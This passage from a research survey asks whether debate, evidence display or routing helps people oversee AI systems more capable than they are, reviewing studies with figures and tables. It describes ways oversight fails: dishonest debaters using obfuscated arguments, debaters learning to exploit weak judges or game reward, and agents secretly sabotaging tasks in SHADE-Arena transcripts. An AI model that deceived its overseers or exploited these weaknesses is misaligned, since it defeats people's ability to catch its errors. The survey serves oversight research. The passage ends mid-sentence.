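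Automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information", may have led people to believe GPT-4's answer at first. Confirmation bias may then have led them to look for evidence that supported it. A long answer makes many claims, most of them true even if the conclusion is false. For instance, an answer about contract law might state the rule correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule will find that GPT-4 was right about it, and may come away more confident in the conclusion.

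Another possibility is that the web itself was misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that search can mislead people who haven't seen an AI answer. In five experiments, people in the US judged whether popular news articles were true. In one, encouraging people to search online made them 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In another, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true". Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to "false or misleading". The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages.

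The effect may be smaller for Recchia and colleagues' questions, because there are probably better sources on surgery than on a false news story published two days earlier. Their study doesn't cleanly separate bias from bad search results, and the two call for different remedies. Hiding the model's answer until people have done their research would help with bias, but not with bad search results.

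Some limited evidence comes from an additional group of ten people, who answered the same 48 questions using web search but without seeing GPT-4's answers. The paper calls them the "no assistance" group, although a search engine is a tool. They were right 73% of the time on average, about as often as GPT-4 and as the people who had both search and GPT-4's answers.

But their scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. Another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few to show much, and they were not assigned to this group at random. Still, the pattern fits the idea that seeing the model's answer pulls everyone's score towards the model's 75%, which helps weak researchers and hurts strong ones.

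Overseers may lose useful information when they read the model's answer first. Suppose a person with a search engine is right 73% of the time, a model is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 39% of two-option questions, and those disagreements will include 73% of the model's errors. In practice, the same questions are often hard for both, so the disagreements would include fewer of the model's errors. But someone who starts from the model's answer and looks for confirmation may rarely disagree with it.

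### Evidence and verdicts

If seeing the model's answer is part of the problem, a tool might work better by showing people evidence and leaving the verdict to them. An early test supports this. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation from ChatGPT raised it to 74%. People took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs.

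These averages hide a large difference between the claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and the ones it got wrong:

| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

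ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had accepted every verdict. The table also suggests that, if its percentages stay fixed, explanations help people more than Wikipedia paragraphs only when the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. Having ChatGPT argue both sides made people defer to it less, but they did no better than people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

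*Human-AI Complementarity*, a later Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found a similar trade-off on sentences that its AI fact-checker was unsure about. When people saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% where the AI's verdict was right and stayed about the same where it was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong. The "unassisted" group could still search the web, so the benefit came from the AI's choice of evidence rather than from access to evidence.

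In a later round with more practised raters, accuracy without the AI's help had risen from 75% to 83% across all the sentences. Showing raters the selected evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. An estimate of what a tool adds can therefore go out of date as people improve, even if the tool stays the same.

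Newer studies broadly agree that showing people verdicts is risky. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's top two answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong.

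But evidence helps only if people use it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once while searching for information with a chatbot, but many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some checked its claims by asking the same chatbot. People who visited more web pages outside the AI tools were not more accurate.

### Why a method should beat deference

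Recchia and colleagues ask researchers to test whether an oversight method beats simply deferring to the AI. In their second study, people improved on their unaided baseline, going from only slightly better than chance to about 74% accuracy. Agreeing with GPT-4 every time would have scored 75% and saved 20 minutes per question.

Overseers who simply defer to the model also score higher when it improves, even though they still catch none of its errors. If researchers compare a method only with unaided people, the method may therefore seem to work better as models get stronger, when people are just deferring to better models.

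Beating deference is not sufficient evidence of oversight, because people can also do that by answering the questions they know and deferring to the AI on the rest (the know-or-defer strategy). The test is much more informative on questions that people can't answer themselves, which is why Recchia and colleagues chose subjects like Lojban.

A reviewer may not strictly need to be more accurate than the model to oversee it well. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right. A reviewer who accepts them all judges 75 correctly. Another reviewer catches 15 of the 25 errors but wrongly rejects 20 right answers, and so judges 70 correctly. If a missed error could be disastrous and rechecking a right answer takes little effort, the second reviewer is the better overseer. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so studies should also report how many of the model's errors people caught and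 how many of its right answers they rejected.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help on two-option questions and did not find a benefit. They consider this weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. In particular, they did not test debates in which the two sides can answer each other over several turns.

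## Does a debate between AIs make a weaker judge more accurate?

Debate has helped weaker judges most clearly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not read. When the judge and the debaters have the same information, the results are mixed. Whether debate counts as an improvement also depends on the baseline, since a judge can be more accurate with a debate than alone and still be less accurate than if they had accepted the stronger model's answer.

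### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two AI debaters, with a person as the judge:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer. They can give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and both train to win as often as possible.

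Suppose the question is where someone should go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali because it is warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. This continues until one debater gives up because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters expect to decide the question, not a full list of pros and cons. A debater who switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through would lose, because they would be conceding that Alaska was not the best answer.

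After training, users need only the opening answer and can skip the debate, because training has rewarded answers that survive a challenge.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a photo of a cat that the judge can't see. The honest debater points out the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the photo shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be visible above or below that spot. Each debater can reveal one pixel, so the liar eventually has to tell a story that a single pixel can disprove.

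Their only formal experiment was a much simpler version without language. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer.

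### The complexity result and its assumptions

The result mentioned earlier, that perfect debaters let a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, follows from the order of the turns. Call the question q and the judge's procedure H. If one debater supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that makes H accept?", which is the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes "is there an x that makes H accept whatever y the opponent chooses?" Each extra turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

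∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas like this cover all of PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. One debater states how many primes are below a billion and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

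This requires the judge to get the final question right and the debaters to find the best move at every turn, however much computation it takes. In the example, the opponent has to know which half contains the wrong count. The judge's evidence must also be genuine, since a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and doubted whether people could always follow the debates. A dispute about a proof thousands of pages long might narrow to one inference that still uses concepts the judge doesn't know. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further, arguing that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's reasoning. It proposes that the AIs resolve their disagreements through a process modelled on mediation instead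 of competing for a judge's vote.

Later theory relaxed the assumption of unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a liar who can take exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting why every part of the code works, and much of the appeal of debate was that nobody would have to do this.

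### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The assumption that debaters can find each other's mistakes failed in practice before anyone had tried it with capable language models. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but could only say that each step had a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the two situations look nearly identical to the judge. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

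Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A liar who says it is prime can split the argument into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to be able to factor the number to reliably know which one to attack, here and at each later split. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

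In their recipe for such an argument, the liar picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The liar asserts it, then repeats the process to defend it. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has been allowed to assume enough falsehoods to support the false answer.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to survive a few of them. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

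Prover-estimator debate is a response to this problem. Its two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

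The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the prover presents ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error is only about one percentage point. The prover therefore earns almost nothing, without the estimator having to find the flaw.

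Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win against a dishonest prover using computing power comparable to the prover's, as long as the argument splits into only a few claims at a time. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

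Their example of a stable argument is that most studies support a certain drug, because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, ρ is 100 for a chain of 100 steps in which every step is essential, and a 1% doubt about each step could leave no confidence in the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate rejects such chains even when they are correct. A judge using it must therefore decline some questions that the AIs can answer, which makes the method less useful but not less safe.

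The theory is also not yet settled. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. One commenter on the online announcement was impressed that anyone had formalised the problem, but did not think the result should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods.

### Experiments with human judges

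Two studies from 2023 and 2024 provide most of the encouraging evidence from human judges. Both used the QuALITY questions from Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment, but with two possible answers instead of four. The judges could not read the story at all, but the debaters could read and quote it. Software marked the genuine quotations, so debaters could not invent them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The debaters were mostly students on New York University's debate team. Consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies.

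The judges' mistakes suggest why debate worked better than consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. (A mistake could have several causes.) More skilful debaters might prevent some of these errors, but greater skill would also make dishonest debaters harder to beat.

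When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for a right one. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

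Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after training and testing them. These judges were right 60% of the time with only the question, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

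The judges' confidence was informative too. After debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. This is useful to an overseer, who can send the uncertain cases elsewhere.

Both studies gave judges questions about fiction, on which the judges had almost no prior opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead tested 507 people on topics drawn from ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed might have to judge a claim about US policy towards them in the 1970s. The researchers divided participants among five conditions and used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and consultants.

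Reading a debate raised people's accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of people who questioned a consultant did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems, because the debate group started ten points lower and finished only nine points higher. With roughly 100 people per condition, a nine-point difference could well be due to chance.

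| Experiment | Debaters | Judge alone | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% | 58% |

The much lower scores in the last row don't mean that debate has got worse, because the participants were ordinary online recruits, many with mistaken beliefs, who read one debate each. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, and the debaters could prove what the story said. Pooling verdicts also helped Carro and colleagues' participants. When the researchers combined answers in groups and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss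 the debate with each other added nothing.

### The verdict depends on the comparison

Human judges are expensive, so *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges instead. This let the study cover nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on every kind of task. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, all but the weakest judge also did better with a debate than alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between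 copies of itself.

Kenton and colleagues note that assigned consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and on the text questions without a hidden article it chose the right one 84% of the time. Debate lost much of its advantage against this version. When there was a hidden article, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than the equivalent form of debate. Without one, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

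The same debate result can look good or bad, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a strong model answers 84 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a weaker judge working alone answers 65 correctly. With a single consultant, the judge agrees with the consultant 85% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. With a debate, the judge picks the correct side 75% of the time.

| Comparison | Right answers out of 100 | Debate's lead |
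|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 50 | 25 |
| The judge alone | 65 | 10 |
| Open consultancy | 74 | 1 |
| Deferring to the strong model | 84 | −9 |

The best comparison depends on how much one trusts the overseen model. Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy to imitate a worst case, in which training has taught a model to sound right whether or not it is. Deference scores 84 only if the model gives its honest best answer. If the model starts lying, deference becomes less accurate, while the debate score could stay at 75 because one debater still argues for the truth. On these numbers, a judge who cares only about accuracy should defer to the model if its answers are right more than 75% of the time, and hold a debate otherwise.

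This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard to judge as well. But overall accuracy also leaves out debate's main benefit, which is that the judge catches more wrong answers. In the example, the judge who uses debate rejects 12 of the model's 16 wrong answers, but also rejects 21 right ones. The judge in open consultancy rejects two or three wrong answers, and the judge who defers rejects none. Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers, whereas judges in open debate were much better at spotting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

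In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people reach 57.6% accuracy. Five commercial models, all chosen by the researchers as weaker than the debaters, scored between 85% and 93% on the same claims before reading any debate. Participants would have been far more accurate if they had asked one of these models and believed it. But that would have been deference, and it would have failed if the model had been trying to mislead them.

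Outside experiments, people mostly use something close to open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge with a consultant. Bowman and colleagues' chatbot experiment had much the same structure. If open consultancy is the current practice, the most relevant evidence for switching to debate is that debate improves on it.

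Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery suggested a different measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025). Their agent score difference is how much better a model scores under an oversight method when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. A larger difference means the method favours honesty more. Michael and colleagues' figures for GPT-4 give a rough illustration, if we use the win rate as the score. GPT-4 consultants convinced the judge 74% of the time when honest and 13% when dishonest, a difference of 61 percentage points. In GPT-4 debates, the honest side won 78% of the time and the dishonest side 22%, a difference of 56 percentage points.

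This measure has the advantage of giving judges no credit for deference. A judge who agrees with every consultant gives honest and dishonest ones the same score, so the difference is zero even if the model is right 95% of the time. In experiments with two answers and assigned sides, though, the measure adds little information beyond judge accuracy, because the difference equals twice the judge's accuracy minus 100 percentage points.

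### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution, and another copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study used five pairings of strong and weak models.

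The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points on three pairings and made no significant difference on the other two. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer incorrect solutions. They rejected correct ones about as often as before.

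In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections rather than just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. In one of these, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%, so the judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and because the two conditions always occurred together, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

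A single opening critique produced almost all of the improvement, and the later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. Omitting the rebuttals would make the method cheaper, but the distinctive part of Irving and colleagues' proposal, in which the debaters gradually narrow a large dispute to a small one, remains largely untested.

Carro and colleagues' AI judges were just as varied. When the researchers planted no beliefs in the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This variation is a reason not to assume that results with AI judges carry over to people, in either direction.

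### When the judge's tool is the overseen model

Overseers can upgrade most tools without changing the system they are checking. In debate, however, the model that helps the judge and the model being overseen are usually copies of the same system. A more capable system is better at finding flaws in arguments but also better at deceiving the judge, so an upgrade could make the judge more or less accurate.

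Debate helped in Khan and colleagues' experiments. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and an AI judge's accuracy rose. More persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the same trend for debate, but little difference between strong and weak debaters when no text was hidden from the judge. In both sets of experiments, though, stronger debaters faced the same judge on the same questions. Engels and colleagues varied the capability gap itself and found that debate became less reliable as the gap grew.

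Most of these studies prompted existing models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them by debate. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that such training makes models less likely to game their reward than ordinary training on AI feedback does. They also cite Wells and others (2026), in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

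Copies of a model also tend to miss the same errors. If one copy misses an error, the other is unlikely to object, and the judge gets no warning. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics mostly erred in this way, approving wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones. A critic from another developer might miss different errors, but the judge would then need a separate reason to trust it.

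The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that debate will leave a person fully understanding why an answer is correct, "not deferring much to the model itself". The results so far only partly fit that hope. On the three pairings where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' study, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so accepting the critic's verdict every time would have worked about as well. The judges did check the critic's objections, but this added little accuracy on these tasks. Checking might add much more if the critic were dishonest, which the experiment didn't test.

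The quotation checker in the QuALITY experiments was different because it was ordinary software and didn't depend on the model's honesty. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this restriction, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. Their 88% is therefore the score of a practised person with two copies of GPT-4 Turbo and a reliable way of checking quotations. The person scores 60% without the models, and nobody knows what the score would be with the models but no checker.

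More checking is not automatically better, however. In a small experiment published online, a researcher wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate 106 questions about them, with three debates per question. The AI judges could not read the descriptions, but they could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims. This is how often the dishonest debater won:

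| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Sometimes the fact-checker misled the judge. In one case, the larger judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the checker answered "no", which made an honest debater look like a liar. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on everything else.

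In a smaller set of 39 debates, the larger judge could make 20 checks, and the dishonest debater never won. A few checks had done more harm than none, but 20 may have been enough to give the judge a fair picture of the text. The harm was partly due to a badly designed checker, and people might choose better questions than these models did. But if a similar pattern holds for human judges, anyone estimating what they can do with debate has to specify how many claims they can check, how reliable the checks are, and which models are debating.

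## Does the person add anything when the AI is the better judge?

When an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together do worse on average than the AI alone. People get some things right that the AI gets wrong, but researchers have found it hard to tell when to trust the person's judgment.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The effect was small, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scores at about the 41st percentile of what the better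 party achieves alone.

Combining people with AI helped when the people were better than the AI at the task, but hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses on decision tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising. Both findings are bad news for scalable oversight, because it consists mostly of decisions and the AI may be better than its overseers.

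Simple arithmetic explains much of the reversal. If a person can overrule an AI, then:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the AI + errors corrected − right answers overruled

A person checking 100 answers from an AI has 40 errors to correct if the AI gets 60 right, but only 10 if it gets 90 right, and they could then wrongly overrule any of the 90 right answers. As the AI improves, the person has to be much more selective about overruling it just to avoid making the results worse.

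These experiments mostly predate current models, and *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that much of the research uses stylised tasks, such as predicting someone's income or whether they will reoffend. Letting people make the final decision is also only one way to combine human and AI judgment.

### Choosing between two separate answers

Another way is routing, in which the person and the AI answer separately and a program selects which answer to use. The person can't defer to the AI because they don't see its answer before giving their own.

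Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual research, long documents and deception. For the deception questions, people read transcripts and said whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and at least three of the more than 420 human participants answered each one. The researchers used the model's most common answer and the participants' majority answer.

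The researchers dropped one source because the AI got 98% of its questions right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to tune the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952. The AI alone scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, so the result is hardly distinguishable from no gain.

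The study calls the participants behind the 49.9% figure "unassisted", but their instructions allowed them to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. The figure is therefore not an unaided baseline, since some participants may have used a search engine and others a chatbot.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Combined with the overall scores, this implies roughly the following split:

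| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 41% | 9% |
| People wrong | 28% | 22% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, scoring 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8%. The actual method gained 0.4 of the 8.9 available percentage points, or about four questions out of a possible 85.

Routing is difficult because, in the table, switching to the people's answers would introduce about three errors for every one it fixed. A router that switches at random therefore loses accuracy. To gain accuracy, a router must be more than three times as likely to switch on a question that only the people get right (9%) as on one that only the AI gets right (28%).

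People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been about 15.5%, but many questions were hard for both.

Even 77.8% is probably too high a ceiling, because a perfect router also benefits from lucky guesses. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the other "judge" is a coin. The coin will be right on about half of the AI's 30 errors, so perfect routing would score about 85%. No real router could find those 15 questions, because the coin's answers carry no information. Similarly, some of the questions that people got right and the AI got wrong reflect knowledge that a router could use, but others are just lucky guesses.

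### Why the AI's confidence was a poor guide

Xu and colleagues' rules relied on confidence. One rule used the people's answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the AI on the questions it is unsure about.

The deception questions failed the first condition. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the AI was more confident in the right one only about half the time, on all 39 measures of confidence the researchers tried. One source of the questions, SHADE-Arena, has transcripts of AI agents doing an ordinary office task, sometimes while secretly carrying out sabotage. The AI confidently misjudged about 40% of these transcripts.

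Adjusting the confidence scores can't solve this. The AI was right on about 77% of the deception questions. If it had reported 77% confidence on every question, its scores would have been calibrated but useless for routing, because they would all have been the same.

On a mixed set of 191 questions, mostly from other subjects, the AI's confidence was much more informative. The best measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time. But the second condition failed, because on the questions the AI was least confident about, people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's 37.7%. Knowing where the AI is likely to be wrong doesn't help much if people are likely to be wrong there too. The tuned rules used the AI's answer on roughly 93–99% of questions.

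The subject of a question might be a better guide to whether a person adds anything. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements between people and the AI and found that people noticed familiar signs of fraud in the SHADE-Arena transcripts, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. On one set of factual questions, people got 12 right that the AI got wrong, and all 12 needed only a single search, such as finding the oldest film Catherine Deneuve had produced. The AI was better at questions that required several linked facts.

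At least for SHADE-Arena, the results don't show skill by either the AI or people. The AI scored 58% on the test portion and people scored 42%, but answering "suspicious" every time would have scored about 67%, because about two-thirds of the transcripts contained sabotage.

### Helping people with the AI's least confident questions

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's accuracy on the questions a router would send them. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

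Most of the gain came from participants adopting the AI's right answers. About two-thirds of it came from the 37.7% of questions the AI had got right, on which participants improved by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the AI had got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to fix on the first suggestion and ignore the second, even when the second was right.

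The improvement nearly disappears when people vote. The majority answer was right 35.2% of the time without the AI's suggestions and 38.5% with them, which beats the AI by one question out of 122. Voting had already removed some of the individual errors that the suggestions would have fixed.

The second kind of help split each question into smaller tasks, nearly nine on average. The AI answered the tasks it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI assembled a final answer. This is close to the idea behind amplification, in which a strong judge comes from weak parts. Overall, majority accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5%, but the results varied enormously:

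- On factual research, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, while the AI alone scored 30%. People answered almost half of the smaller tasks. With only 20 questions this is weak evidence, but it is what complementarity should look like.
- On long documents, accuracy rose by 25 points to 62.5%, exactly what the AI scored alone. The AI had passed only 0.5% of the smaller tasks to people, so there was hardly any human contribution to measure.
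- On deception, accuracy was 0% on all 17 questions.

Tossing a coin would have got about half of the deception questions right, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the procedure rather than in people's judgment. According to the researchers, the AI based the smaller tasks on the topic of each conversation instead of on what the overseer needed to know. If an assistant had given suspicious gardening advice, the tasks were about gardening, so people who might have noticed that the assistant was up to something were never asked about it.

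Any method that lets an AI divide up the work of overseeing another AI has a serious problem. People can correctly answer every question they are given and still miss sabotage that none of the questions cover.

### Fact-checking, where routing worked

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues got a better result from the same basic method. They had both people and an AI fact-checker judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed.

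When no more than 62% agreed, the researchers used the people's majority rating instead. This applied to 280 sentences and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a significant gain of about 30 sentences. The comparison with Xu and colleagues' study shows what made the difference:

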